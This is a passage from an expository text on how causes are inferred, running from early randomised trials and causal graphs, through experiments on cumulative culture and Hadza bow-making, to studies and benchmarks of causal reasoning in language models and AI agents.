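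Random assignment also lets researchers calculate how likely chance alone would be to produce a result. Twelve sailors can form 66 different pairs. If Lind had drawn lots and none of his remedies had worked, the chance that the two sailors who recovered best were both in the fruit group would have been 1 in 66. He may have chosen the pairs some other way, so this calculation may not apply to his trial.

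In 1948 Britain's Medical Research Council published a trial of the antibiotic streptomycin against tuberculosis. The statistician Austin Bradford Hill had used random numbers to assign patients to either the drug with bed rest or bed rest alone. Sealed envelopes hid the assignments, so doctors deciding whether to admit a patient didn't know which treatment came next and couldn't steer healthier patients towards the drug. The experts who judged the X-rays didn't know who had received the drug, so their hopes couldn't influence their judgments.

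After six months, 4 of the 55 patients on streptomycin had died, compared with 14 of the 52 on bed rest alone. If the drug had made no difference, random assignment would have put four or fewer of those 18 deaths in the streptomycin group only about once in 160 times.

### Why the lottery works

In the ice cream town, seeing and doing gave different answers because shorts were evidence about the weather. For a treatment *x* and an outcome *y*, let *u* stand for everything else that affects the outcome, including things nobody has thought of. Sicker patients may be more likely to get a drug, just as late drought weeks are more likely to include a prayer, so P(u | x) can differ from P(u). But if a lottery decides *x*, nothing in *u* can affect who gets the treatment, and the two are equal. Seeing then gives the same answer as doing:

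P(y | x) = P(y | do(x))

On a causal graph, the lottery replaces every arrow into the treatment with a single arrow from the lottery. This works even if nobody knows what *u* contains, whereas holding the weather fixed in the ice cream town works only if someone suspects that the weather matters.

If the townspeople in the 1,000-week example had tossed a coin each week to decide whether to pray, the weeks with prayer and the weeks without it would each have included about 100 late drought weeks and 400 others. In each group, it would have rained in about 30 of the late drought weeks and 40 of the others, or 14% of all weeks in the group.

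Random assignment makes the two groups match only on average. In a small trial, most of the sickest patients may end up in one group by chance. Random assignment also keeps other factors from influencing which treatment patients are assigned, but not whether they take it. If the sickest patients stop taking their pills, a comparison of those who took them with those who didn't is confounded again.

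Researchers cannot always assign people to groups at random. In the 1950s Fisher suggested that a gene might cause people both to smoke and to get lung cancer, and nobody could refute him with an experiment that made randomly chosen people smoke for thirty years. In such cases researchers have to decide which factors to hold fixed, and causal graphs help them choose. The American geneticist Sewall Wright was drawing such graphs by 1920, and Pearl later worked out general rules for using them.

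Researchers can use causal graphs to avoid holding the wrong thing fixed. Among wet lawns, rain is less likely where a sprinkler was on, because the sprinkler already accounts for the water. A researcher who studied only wet lawns might therefore conclude that sprinklers keep rain away. The graph has arrows from both rain and the sprinkler to the wet lawn, so anyone who knows the rules for reading it can see beforehand that studying only wet lawns would be misleading.

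None of these methods prevents selective reporting. A researcher can run ten randomised trials of a useless drug and publish only the best one. In 2005 leading medical journals began to require researchers to register trials before enrolling patients, so that others could notice missing results. Systematic reviews also under-report failures when failed studies never reach the reviewers, so Hong and Henrich are too generous in saying that such reviews largely avoid this problem.

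### An old ability with new methods

The late arrival of controlled experiment fits the weak cultural claim well. Lind, Fisher and Hill supplied ways of handling confounded data, where two possible causes usually occur together. Trackers had managed without these methods because a hunt rarely requires anyone to separate such causes. The history of rainmaking shows that intelligent people can be wrong for a long time when they do have to separate them.

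This history gives much less support to the strong claim. Xunzi asked what would have happened without a sacrifice, and van Helmont saw that drawing lots could settle a dispute about bloodletting. Neither could have learned this from an established practice of randomised trials, because none existed. People had to understand something about the difference between causes and coincidences before they could invent better ways to tell them apart.

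The trackers infer the causes of unfamiliar signs without the scholarly training that Xunzi and van Helmont had. A defender of the strong claim could fairly answer that those two men were exceptional scholars with long intellectual traditions behind them, and that new cultural practices can create new mental abilities, as Heyes argues about reading. But this doesn't explain how the trackers make their inferences.

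People today don't necessarily reason better than the Yi diviners' clients. As Hong and Henrich observe, most people in modern societies would dismiss a diagnosis from chicken bones without looking at any data, because they grew up with different beliefs about what can cause what. They mostly rely on scientists to run trials. Culture has given them better starting beliefs and sources, but this needn't change how they reason about a new correlation.

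The moderate claim is harder to assess from history because the hunters, diviners and physicians all grew up among people who talked about causes. Their successes can't show what any of them would have understood alone.

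## Tools that improve without anyone understanding them

People kept up rain rituals for centuries although the rituals did nothing. The poisoned arrows of the !Xõ do kill large animals, but this doesn't prove that whoever developed them understood why they work. Archaeologists have little besides tools from which to infer how early humans thought, and some take a tool's success as evidence that its developers understood it. Gärdenfors and Lombard (2018), in *Causal Cognition, Force Dynamics and Early Hunting Technologies*, distinguish seven grades of causal thinking and analyse how much causal thinking people needed for stabbing spears, throwing spears, bows and poisoned arrows. According to *Probing the Cultural Constitution of Causal Cognition*, making and improving tools typically requires people to understand causes and effects, or at least to experiment with them.

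But tools can also improve in a way that resembles natural selection. People copy the versions that worked best for others, change them slightly, on purpose or by accident, and keep the changes that help. In *Cumulative Culture*, Derex (2026) defines cumulative culture as the gradual improvement of cultural traits as innovations accumulate across people and generations. Researchers compare it to a ratchet because each generation starts from the best version so far rather than slipping back to the beginning.

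An invented example shows how much tools can improve without anyone understanding them. Suppose the quality scores of all possible bows are spread evenly between 0 and 100, and nobody can predict a bow's score without building it. The scores of *n* bows chosen at random divide the range into *n* + 1 gaps of equal average size, so the best bow scores 100 × *n*/(*n* + 1) on average, or about 83 for someone who builds five. If everyone starts from scratch, the fifth generation will do no better than the first. If each person inherits the best bow so far and tries five more, the best score averages 91 in the second generation and 96 in the fifth, even though people only need to know which bow worked best.

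*Cumulative culture spontaneously emerges in artificial navigators who are social and memory-guided* (2022) describes a simulation with even simpler learners, which could only head for a goal, stay close to a companion and remember a route. Newcomers benefited from following experienced navigators along an established route, and their own tendency to head for the goal improved it. Routes became more efficient over the generations, although none of the navigators could reason about them.

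### A wheel on a track

In 2019 Maxime Derex, Jean-François Bonnefon, Robert Boyd and Alex Mesoudi published an experiment on whether people also improve an object without coming to understand it. French university students tried to make a wheel roll down a track as fast as possible. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could go in any of 12 positions, so there were 20,736 possible wheels. The students worked in chains of five. Each student had five tries, and the next student saw the settings and results of the last two tries.

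The wheel's speed depends on its moment of inertia and its centre of mass. The moment of inertia measures how hard it is to make the wheel spin. A weight of mass *m* at distance *r* from the axle adds *mr*² to it, so moving a weight twice as far out quadruples its contribution. The centre of mass affects how the wheel starts, and the wheel gets a better start if the top and right weights are further out than the others. But moving them out also increases the moment of inertia, so the fastest wheel balances the two effects.

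In 14 chains, wheels became faster from one generation to the next. The average speed on the last try was equivalent to about 29 seconds per metre in the first generation and about 25 in the fifth. The best possible wheel would have taken about 23. After their five tries, the students looked at ten pairs of wheels and said which wheel in each pair would be faster, or whether they would be equally fast. Guessing would give 3.3 right answers on average. Students in the first generation averaged 4.6 and those in the fifth 4.5, so their understanding had not improved along with the wheels.

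In another 14 chains, students could also pass on a written theory of what made the wheel fast, but this made no clear difference to speed. Only 6 of the 56 students who inherited a theory got one that covered both inertia and the centre of mass. Those whose theory covered only one of these understood that one better than students without a theory did, but understood the other worse, apparently because they mostly tried wheels that fitted the theory. A later study, *Social learning preserves both useful and useless theories by canalizing learners’ exploration* (Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2025), used theories that ranged from accurate to misleading. It found that inherited theories narrowed what people tried whether or not the theories were right.

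The students did understand something, however, since they scored better than chance and often placed the centre of mass towards the upper right, where it helps. Derex and colleagues acknowledged that such intuitions had certainly sped up the improvement. The experiment therefore shows that wheels can improve without understanding increasing, but not how well the chains would have done with no understanding at all.

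### Bow-makers in Tanzania

Students have no experience building wheels like this one, so they may understand it less well than people understand a technology they depend on. The Hadza of northern Tanzania hunt with bows they make themselves, and boys start imitating their elders' bow-making as young as three. ASU News' *Researchers take aim at the evolution of traditional technologies* (2021) describes a study by Jacob Harris, Robert Boyd and Brian Wood. Harris and Wood lived with Hadza hunters for several months and interviewed 64 skilled bow-makers, aged 15 to 77, from five camps.

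They asked how small changes to a bow would affect the arrow's speed or the noise the bow makes. They asked, for example, about draw weight (the strength needed to pull the string) and brace height (the distance between the string and the inside of the bow at rest). A greater brace height tends to slow the arrow, because the string pushes it over a shorter distance. Bow-makers have to balance many such effects, because a change that improves one feature can make another worse.

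The researchers compared the answers with engineering and experimental results and found that the bow-makers understood some of the trade-offs but not others. Some design choices seemed to follow custom rather than aim for the best performance. Older men did not know significantly more than younger ones, and the researchers found no evidence that a few experts understood bows much better than everyone else.

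These interviews are good evidence that people can maintain an excellent technology with incomplete causal knowledge. They are weaker evidence about how the bow developed, because the men who first made the important changes might have understood them and passed on only the design. A man might also know by feel how to correct a slow bow without being able to say what a change in brace height would do.

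The bow-makers' mistakes also don't mean they only track correlations. A man who wrongly believes that brace height makes no difference still expects other changes to a bow to alter how it shoots. Harris thinks causal understanding probably matters more for some parts of Hadza hunting technology than for others.

### Taking the pattern away

The wheel experiment measured understanding but didn't control how useful understanding could be. Saral, Ibáñez de Aldecoa and Derex controlled that with a computer version of the wheel in *The roles of cultural transmission and causal reasoning in the cultural evolution*. They ran two experiments, each with 450 people recruited online and divided into three conditions of 30 five-person chains.

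In the first condition, people moved the four weights, watched the simulated wheel roll and earned up to 40 pence per try depending on its speed. In the second, they moved four sliders and saw only the payoff. Each setting earned the same as the corresponding wheel, but they weren't told about the wheel. In the third, the sliders looked the same, but the computer had shuffled the payoffs at random among the settings. Each setting's payoff stayed fixed within a chain but gave no clue to the payoff of any other setting. As in 2019, each person had five tries and passed the last two on to the next person in the chain.

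Average payoffs rose in all three conditions. The table shows the estimated gain per generation in pence, with 95% credible intervals (ranges that have a 95% probability of containing the true value under the statistical model).

| Condition | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Wheel | 1.23 (0.50 to 1.95) | 0.74 (0.13 to 1.39) |
| Sliders with the wheel's payoffs | 1.61 (0.85 to 2.36) | 1.01 (0.42 to 1.63) |
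| Sliders with shuffled payoffs | 1.29 (0.60 to 1.98) | 0.97 (0.51 to 1.43) |

The third row answers the question the 2019 experiment left open. With shuffled payoffs, no theory of the sliders could have helped anyone choose a better setting, so people could improve only by finding a good setting by chance and keeping it.

People still did better when the payoffs had a pattern. In the first experiment, those who used sliders with the wheel's payoffs earned about 11 pence more per try than those with shuffled payoffs (interval 6.9 to 14.9). Some of this advantage was luck, because people in every condition tended to begin with symmetrical settings, perhaps for their neat look. Symmetrical wheels always rolled and earned 22.6 pence on average, while other wheels rolled only 32% of the time and averaged 8.4 pence. This tendency therefore gave people a head start unless the payoffs were shuffled.

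In the second experiment, Saral and colleagues made one weight twice as heavy as the others and asked for the slowest wheel that would still roll down the track. Symmetrical settings now had no advantage, and the difference between the two slider conditions fell to about 4 pence (1.8 to 6.0), mainly from the first three generations. The best settings were close to ones at which the wheel wouldn't roll at all, so someone who correctly worked out which way to move the sliders could easily go too far and earn nothing. A rough idea of the causes helped people find the right range of settings but not make fine adjustments within it.

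The researchers predicted that the gap between the two slider conditions would widen over the generations, but it did not reliably widen in either experiment. So there is good evidence that a pattern raised payoffs, but little evidence that it made them rise faster from one generation to the next.

Seeing a wheel did not reliably increase people's earnings. The estimated benefit was 1.05 pence in the first experiment (−1.7 to 3.9) and 0.43 in the second (−1.8 to 2.6), so a modest benefit or a small loss remains possible. The wheel did affect which settings people tried. From the first try, people who saw it tended to put the centre of mass on the side that suited the goal, while people with sliders usually started with symmetrical settings. But people with wheels also tried a wider range of settings, and by the end those with sliders and the same payoffs had found similar settings.

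Saral and colleagues credit the difference between the two slider conditions to causal reasoning, but a person or a program could produce it by following a simpler rule, "if the payoff went up, move the sliders further the same way". This rule would work better with the wheel's payoffs than with shuffled ones. Because people chose the settings themselves, we also can't tell from their success whether they distinguished doing from seeing, just as we couldn't with the baby kicking at a mobile. The 4 pence measures how much people gained from having a pattern to learn, however they learned it.

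### Copying needs explaining too

François Osiurak and colleagues argue that understanding plays a much larger role. They ran their own wheel experiment, published in 2021, and concluded that reasoning about physical objects, which they call technical reasoning, is important for improving tools. Saral and colleagues accept that improvement and understanding sometimes increase together. But that correlation doesn't show that understanding produced the improvement, because people who inherit a better wheel may learn more from it.

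In *Bringing cumulative technological culture beyond copying versus reasoning*, Osiurak, Nicolas Claidière and Giovanni Federico draw on research in cognitive science to argue that people need causal understanding to reproduce what others do with tools. For example, an apprentice who watches a bow-maker scrape a piece of wood, then makes exactly the same number of strokes on a thicker piece, will get a bad bow. He needs to realise that the strokes are meant to make the wood bend properly.

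The slider experiments can't refute this argument, because they made copying trivial. The next person in a chain saw the exact settings and could enter them again without knowing what any slider did. People copying a real object sometimes have only the finished product and must work out how to make it. *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture*, a 2015 study by Elena Zwirner and Alex Thornton in which people made and improved baskets, attributes much of their success to causal reasoning. Zwirner and Thornton think early humans could have worked out how to make simple tools the same way, but that this is less plausible when it is hard to see how an object was made.

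In *The cognitive reality of causal understanding*, Heyes argues that each side leaves a term undefined. Osiurak and colleagues first treat causal understanding, causal reasoning and technical reasoning as the same thing, then describe technical reasoning as one kind of causal reasoning. They distinguish it from associative learning by saying it represents unobservable things, such as forces. But they don't make clear whether it is a special way of thinking or just ordinary reasoning about physical objects. If it is ordinary reasoning, Heyes argues, their evidence shows only that people in Western cultures today tend to use general intelligence when dealing with tools.

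The researchers who emphasise copying have the opposite problem. They define copying by its result, so anyone who sees a person do something and then does the same has copied them. This definition is enough for a mathematical model of how practices spread, but it leaves out what happens in the copier's mind. If the apprentice has to work out the bow-maker's purpose before he can match the result, "copying" may include the reasoning it was supposed to replace.

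Saral and colleagues' results bear on Heyes's question about technical reasoning. If people had a powerful special ability to reason about physical objects, participants who saw a wheel should have earned more than those who saw only sliders. They did not reliably earn more, which makes a general ability more plausible, at least for adjusting an unfamiliar device. Inventing a device may be different. Derex still considers it open whether cumulative culture depends on causal reasoning or only benefits from it.

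### Inferring minds from tools

A good tool is weak evidence that its makers understood it, because people can also arrive at one by keeping whatever works. Suppose good bows would appear in 90% of societies whose bow-makers understood the mechanics and in 60% of those whose bow-makers only kept what worked. An archaeologist who considered the two kinds of society equally likely before digging up a good bow should then be only 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 60% confident that its makers understood the mechanics. A practice can also survive without working, since Saral, Singh and colleagues found that chains of people can keep wasteful solutions that do nothing.

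In the shuffled condition, culture improved the payoffs without giving anyone an understanding of the sliders, because there was nothing to understand. This is evidence that culture can improve results without causal reasoning in some tasks, but it doesn't show whether causal reasoning itself comes from culture. The participants were adults who presumably already had plenty of it. Heyes asks separately whether technical reasoning is an instinct or a cognitive gadget, and a successful bow-making tradition is consistent with either answer.

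Understanding may become more valuable when circumstances change. In *Environmental variability shapes the representational format of cultural learning*, chains of people passed on advice about fishing. They mostly passed on which bait to use when conditions stayed the same, but said more about which fish to aim for when the causal structure changed between generations. Advice about fish could still help a successor who needed different bait. Even then, many people recommended particular baits that might no longer work, and only the chains in stable conditions improved over six generations. An experiment that uses a fixed wheel with fixed payoffs therefore tests copying under unusually favourable conditions.

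The chains were also short. Five people with five tries each could test at most 25 of the 20,736 settings, and a real bow has more than four features. With ten features and 12 options for each, there would be about 62 billion possible bows, and most would probably shoot badly or not at all. Bow-makers can avoid most of the bad ones by making small changes to a bow that works. That strategy doesn't help when payoffs are shuffled, because the settings next to a good one are no better than any others.

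In *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* (2024), Derex and colleagues gave people a different task, combining things to make innovations. Individuals who returned for repeated sessions did better than chains or groups with the same total time. A real tradition, however, can outlast any individual. It also has many members, so one person's bad choice is less likely to erase a useful discovery, as it could in these chains.

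But people in real traditions rarely get such clear results. In the experiments, people could see from the computer or a timer exactly how well each setting had worked, and nothing else affected the score. A hunter's success depends on his strength, his aim and the local animals as well as his bow. A young man who copies the best hunter's bow may be copying features that have nothing to do with the hunter's success.

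## What language models can learn about causes from text and from acting

Each student in Derex's wheel experiment inherited two wheels and their speeds, whereas a language model is trained on a large share of what people have written, including much of what they have found out about causes.

Most of a model's training consists of predicting the next word. The model receives the start of a passage and gives every possible next word a probability. (Strictly, it predicts tokens, which can be parts of words.) Training then adjusts billions of internal numbers to reduce this quantity, averaged over trillions of words:

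−log P(next word | preceding words)

A language model is trained to reduce its loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave the actual next word. The loss is 0.69 if that probability was 0.5, and 3.0 if it was 0.05. The formula contains nothing about causes. If people in novels and diaries often eat ice cream while wearing shorts, a model lowers its loss by expecting ice cream to be mentioned after shorts, whatever the reason for the connection. This is passive learning, because the model did nothing to produce the text.

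### What correlations leave open

Suppose someone in the ice cream town does record the weather, and finds that wearing shorts and buying ice cream are unrelated once the weather is held fixed. Three causal graphs still fit the data. The sun may cause both the shorts and the ice cream purchases, or shorts may bring out the sun, which leads people to buy ice cream, or ice cream purchases may bring out the sun, which leads people to wear shorts. Recording more days wouldn't rule out the last two. People reject them because they already know that clothes and desserts don't affect the sky.

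Some patterns of correlation are more informative. If rain and the sprinkler are unrelated to each other but each is correlated with a wet lawn, and no hidden factor is involved, both must be causes of the wet lawn. If the wet lawn caused either of them, rain and the sprinkler would be correlated with each other. In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?*, Jin, Liu and colleagues (2024) listed all 6,325 structurally different causal graphs with two to six factors and found that they produce only 2,376 patterns of correlation, an average of about 2.7 graphs per pattern.

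The 2022 LessWrong post that Evans was answering, which also used the example of shorts and ice cream, argued that training on a fixed collection of data leaves models "causally confused". Such a model keeps any correlation that helps it predict, including those that a confounder produces. More varied data don't solve the problem. For example, a model might be trained on data from equal numbers of residents of the town where half the days are sunny and the town where nine in ten are, with no clue to who lives where. The chance of ice cream on a shorts day is 0.50 in one town and 0.59 in the other. The best single prediction from the pooled data, 0.55, is wrong in both towns.

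According to the post, the trouble would be worse when people use such a model to make decisions. Shorts are a useful clue as long as the model only predicts. If a seller hands out shorts on its advice, they stop being a useful clue, and the model's training data includes no town where anyone did this.

One commenter objected that a neural network can detect factors that nobody recorded. For example, passages about shorts also mention sunscreen and crowded beaches, so a model could infer that something connects them. The authors replied that it could guess at a confounder but couldn't confirm the guess without data from interventions or labels for the source of each piece of data. Another commenter also objected, arguing that better models compress their data more and that assuming false causes makes data harder to compress. If the sun affects ten things, a model that represents the sun needs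 ten links, while one that links every pair directly needs 45. This is a good reason to expect large models to represent the sun. But causal graphs that imply the same correlations may compress the data equally well, so compression doesn't always determine the direction of causation.

Commenters also suggested training the model further in the setting where people will use it. The authors thought this might only teach it the false correlations of the new setting. The most important objection for language models came from Evans, who said that people write about causes, so a model that predicts their writing has much more to learn from than one trained on a table of clothes and purchases.

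### Experiments that other people did

A language model might be given this passage to continue: "The kiosk tossed a coin for each customer and gave free shorts to half of them. Over the next month, their ice cream purchases..." A model that had learned only that shorts and ice cream tend to occur together would predict "rose". One that had learned from many reports of giveaways and trials would give a high probability to "did not change". The second model would be estimating P(report of *y* | report that someone did *x*), an ordinary conditional probability that a passive learner can get from text. But if the reports are honest and complete, this probability will be close to P(*y* | do(*x*)).

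Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023), make the same point about scientific papers. Data from an experiment are still experimental when someone else reads them. Text also describes people finding faults in machines and programs, including their guesses, tests and explanations.

Written reports are often neither honest nor complete. The Chinese records of predictions about babies' sex, for example, seem to leave out many failures. A model trained to predict those records would do best by assigning a high probability to success. It would need other text, such as Xunzi's remark about rain or a modern book on selective reporting, to learn why the records mislead. Passive learners can therefore get data about interventions from text, but writers have already chosen what to include.

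### Reciting causes and inferring them

Matej Zečević, Moritz Willig and colleagues argued in 2023 that language models are "causal parrots". On their account, a model can correctly answer that smoking causes cancer because people have often written that it does, and the model has learned correlations among the words in sentences about causes. They concluded, as quoted by Lampinen and colleagues, that models "simply recite the causal knowledge embedded in the data" and should not be expected to handle causal questions beyond it.

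In *LLMs Struggle to Balance Reasoning and World Knowledge in Causal Narrative Understanding*, Yamin, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested models on stories that contradict common knowledge. In one, a stressful job leads to lack of sleep, which makes someone happier. The models often answered from what usually happens rather than from the story. They also tended to treat whatever the story mentioned first as the cause. The models dated from 2024 and included GPT-4o, but even they did much better when the researchers asked for the story's whole causal graph and read the answers off it. They could evidently extract the right causes from the text but often failed to use them when answering directly.

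Jin and colleagues removed familiar facts altogether in their test, Corr2Cause. The model is told which of the factors A, B, C and so on are correlated and which are independent, and has to decide whether a causal claim about them must be true, assuming no hidden factors. If A and C are independent but each is correlated with B, then A must cause B, as with the rain and the lawn. If A and C are correlated but become independent once B is held fixed, it doesn't follow that A causes B, because three causal graphs fit.

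Only about 15% of the claims in the test are valid, so a model that always said "no" would be right 85% of the time. Jin and colleagues therefore report F1, which combines precision (the share of claims called valid that really are) with recall (the share of valid claims that the model found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A model that always answers "no" finds no valid claims, so it scores zero. The table gives scores out of 100 from Jin and colleagues and from *Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar, 2025).

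| Model and method | F1 |
|---|---|
| Tossing a coin | 20 |
| GPT-4, asked directly (2023) | 29 |
| RoBERTa, after training on similar questions | 95 |
| The same, with the claims reworded | 55 |
| The same, with the factors renamed | 68 |
| DeepSeek-R1, with the method in one prompt (2025) | 65 |
| OpenAI o3-mini, with the method in one prompt (2025) | 66 |
| DeepSeek-R1, with the method in four prompts (2025) | 80 |
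| OpenAI o3-mini, with the method in four prompts (2025) | 84 |

RoBERTa, a small language model, scored 95 after training, but its score dropped a lot when Jin and colleagues renamed the factors from A, B and C to Z, Y and X. It had learned a good deal about how the questions were written. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini had no special training for the test. They are reasoning models, which developers train to write out their reasoning at length before they answer.

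Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar told these models how to solve the problem. The method starts by linking every pair of factors, then removes the link between any two that are independent, either outright or with other factors held fixed. It then orients as many arrows as the pattern allows and checks whether the claim holds in every remaining graph. Giving the models one stage at a time helped considerably. The statisticians and philosophers who devised the method had done the hardest part, much as a teacher does when explaining control of variables. Models still can't follow the method correctly just by reciting facts about A and B, because there are no such facts.

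Roy and Parbhoo (2026), in *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape*, argue that ordinary training can't fully solve the problem. In large graphs, the descriptions of two different cases can be almost identical. If the similarity between a right and a wrong answer is 1 − δ, the difference between the scores that a certain kind of model gives them is at most Bκ√(2δ), where B and κ are fixed limits on the model. If both limits are 1, the difference is at most 0.2 when δ is 0.02, and at most 0.02 when δ is 0.0002. The proof makes the idealised assumption that training hardly changes how the model represents its input.

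Their remedy is to ask the model many small questions, such as whether C would change if someone set A, and let a separate program combine the answers. But the model gets no new data, because nobody actually sets A and the model answers from the same description as before. The correct answer to every question in their larger test was "no", so the results don't show whether the method can recognise a valid claim.

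### High scores and easy questions

Other tests supply the causal graph and ask for a calculation. Recent reasoning models regularly score above 90% on CLadder, one of the most widely used of these tests. Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, doubt that these scores reflect causal reasoning. Many CLadder questions give P(*y* | *x*) and P(*y* | not *x*) and ask whether doing *x* would make *y* more likely. Comparing the two figures nearly always gives the expected answer, but the same shortcut would fail in the ice cream town, where it would wrongly suggest handing out shorts.

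Clarke and colleagues trained a random forest, a simple statistical classifier, on superficial features of the questions, and it got 87% right. They also deleted the causal graph and background conditions from the questions, which left too little information for a proper calculation. The accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. This shows that the models could score well without doing the calculation, but it doesn't prove that they were incapable of it, because a model that can use a graph might compare the two figures instead when it has no graph. CLadder questions have been public since 2023, so newer models may have been trained on them.

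Causal problems generated at random can have the same weakness as CLadder. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) generated such problems for *Towards a Universal Causal Reasoner* and found that 58% of the questions about interventions and what-ifs could be answered correctly with a simpler calculation. For many of these, treating an intervention as an observation was enough. On a test with a smaller share of such questions, GPT-5.4-mini averaged 46%, and two small open models rose from about 25% to just over 50% after training on other generated problems. The training also improved their results on outside tests, including Corr2Cause.

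A more demanding test uses invented data that a model can't have seen. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) gave models a story, a table of figures and tools for analysing them. In one story, farmers receive a subsidy for irrigation, and irrigation increases soil erosion. An unmeasured property of the soil affects both whether farmers irrigate and how much soil they lose. Some questions can't be answered from the data, and the right response is to say so. Averaged over three runs, GPT-6 Astra got 96% of the tasks with discrete answers right, compared with 81% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 79% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each run had only about 34 such tasks, but a model couldn't score 96% merely by repeating familiar causal facts.

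The parrot argument may still apply to methods, since a model could have learned from textbooks how to recognise a confounder and when to hold a factor fixed. But a student who correctly applies a textbook method to new data is reasoning about causes.

### An agent trained on recordings

Lampinen and colleagues tested whether passive learning can also teach a system to do its own experiments. They used simulated systems of five factors, A to E, and drew a new causal graph for each one. An expert program set each factor in turn and observed what happened to the others. It then received a goal, such as making E as high as possible, and chose the best intervention:

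do(A), do(B), do(C), do(D), do(E), then the best action for the goal

The researchers recorded many of these sessions and trained a neural network to predict the expert's next action. This is very similar to training a language model to predict the next word. The network never acted during training, so none of its training data showed the results of its own actions.

In every recorded system, D had no direct or indirect effect on E, although a confounder could make the two correlated. The researchers then let the network act in new systems where D did affect E, including some where setting D was the best way to raise E. The network tried each factor, found that D affected E, and used D to raise E almost as well as possible. A network that had memorised facts about the factors would have ignored D.

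The network could have achieved some of this success with simpler rules, such as repeating whichever trial action had produced the highest E or choosing the factor most strongly correlated with E. The researchers tested two rules of each kind, and the network's choices matched the best possible choices significantly better than they matched those of any rule. To succeed, the network had to intervene on the new systems rather than only observe them.

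Another version had ten factors, and a cue marked the five that mattered. The network learned to test only the marked ones, even in combinations that had never occurred in the recordings.

Explanations helped in a harder task, in which the network had to find out whether colour, shape or texture decided which object earned a reward. In one set of recordings, the rewarded object always stood out in all three ways, so the networks couldn't learn from the recordings alone which one mattered. The researchers also trained some networks to predict explanations that mentioned only shape. When colour, shape and texture later pointed to different objects, those networks chose by shape. The explanations had resolved an ambiguity in the data, much as an adult's remark that "the block can make it go" helped toddlers with the toy plane.

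Finally, the researchers gave a text version of this task to Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict the next word. The prompt contained four worked examples in which two of the three features, such as colour and shape, decided the reward. Chinchilla could solve a new case where texture decided the reward, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning.

So a passive learner can acquire a method for finding causes that works on causes it has never encountered, which contradicts the strongest version of the parrot argument. This doesn't show that a learner can discover causes without interventions, because the recordings contained many and the network made more during the test.

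The conditions also favored the network. The expert never ran a bad experiment, and the supply of recordings was effectively unlimited. The researchers had chosen the factors and given the network one action for each, just as the adult in a blicket experiment decides that the blocks are what matter. The recordings also required an expert who already knew how to experiment, so the study doesn't explain how the first expert might learn.

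### Models as cultural technologies

In 2023 Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and Alison Gopnik proposed that language models are best understood as cultural technologies which, like writing, printing and libraries, pass on what people have already learned. They contrasted this with exploration by children, who look for the truth about the world and revise their beliefs when the evidence goes against them. Training a model to predict text rewards it for matching what people wrote, whether or not they were right. In 2025 Henry Farrell, Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans extended the comparison to markets and bureaucracies, which also gather and summarise what many people know. They thought it misleading to regard large models as intelligent agents.

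The Chinese records illustrate what is right about this view. A child who kept guessing babies' sexes and checking would eventually notice that the guesses were no better than chance, but a model that only predicted the records would not.

But passing on knowledge and seeking truth overlap. People have written down their methods of discovery as well as their conclusions, and Lampinen's network learned such a method from records alone. Predicting honest reports of experiments also requires some grasp of how experiments turn out. The wheel-builders and the Hadza bow-makers show that people, too, can pass on successful techniques that they only partly understand. Someone who mostly repeats what others have said can still run experiments.

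The view also describes a model's training on text better than it describes what developers now do afterwards.

### Learning from results

After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a person or program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. DeepSeek-R1, for example, wrote several answers to each question, and the training favoured those that scored above the group's average. Because the answers were to the same question and differed by chance, the question's difficulty couldn't explain why one scored higher than another. But two answers usually differ in many steps, like the two ramps that differed in both slope and surface, so it takes many comparisons to find out which steps helped.

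When the task is to repair a program or operate a computer, the model also sees what its actions do. This is first-person causal learning, broadly like the baby's with the mobile. Lange and Kording point out that being able to act can greatly simplify causal learning, and often removes the need to work out causes from observational data.

Reinforcement can also teach causal calculation more directly. In *CauSim*, Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar (2026) had language models write small simulated worlds as computer programs, so that running a program gave the true result of any intervention. They gave the factors in these worlds meaningless four-letter names and rewarded a model for correct answers. The model then did better on medical questions it had not been trained on.

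Some language models work as agents, which take a series of actions towards a goal. *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such agents can find causes by choosing their own experiments. An agent learns, for example, that a greenhouse's output has fallen. It has 15 experiments to find out why and recommend a repair, with about 25 controls to choose from. The researchers assigned each control's causal role at random, so knowing about real greenhouses helps little. Some of the data contain confounders, and sometimes the correlation points in the opposite direction to the true effect.

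An agent passes if its repair achieves at least 90% of the best possible improvement and its account of the causes is mostly right. GPT-6 Astra passed in 43% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%, averaged over three runs. The table shows how far three of the models got in their first run of 54 cases.

| Step | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed a control that affects the true cause, without changing others | 94% | 59% | 57% |
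| Also tried it in the direction that helps | 89% | 44% | 54% |
| Tried a repair that works | 50% | 39% | 6% |
| Recommended a repair that works | 50% | 39% | 2% |
| Also explained the causes correctly | 41% | 17% | 2% |

The first row comes close to measuring control of variables. GPT-6 Astra nearly always isolated a relevant factor, but often failed to find the right dose or a second control that it also needed. No model repaired more than 6% of the systems in which two independent causes had each contributed to the fall. Some of the difficulty was in keeping track of earlier results. Agents normally saw only their latest result and their own notes, and giving GPT-6 Astra the full history raised its pass rate from 41% to 56%.

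In a companion test, where the question named the cause or decision of interest, Gemini 3.1 Pro got 90% right with its best set-up. It almost never succeeded at the repairs, where it had to choose what to test.

A simple program found working repairs in 51% of cases, compared with 53% for the best agent, GPT-6 Astra. The program ranked the controls by their correlation with output and then tested the most promising ones. Finding a repair therefore doesn't always require sophisticated reasoning if one can run experiments, but the program was poor at explaining the causes. Both the program and the agent did more than pass on existing knowledge, because they discovered something that Chen and colleagues had just invented and nobody had written about.

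### From models back to people

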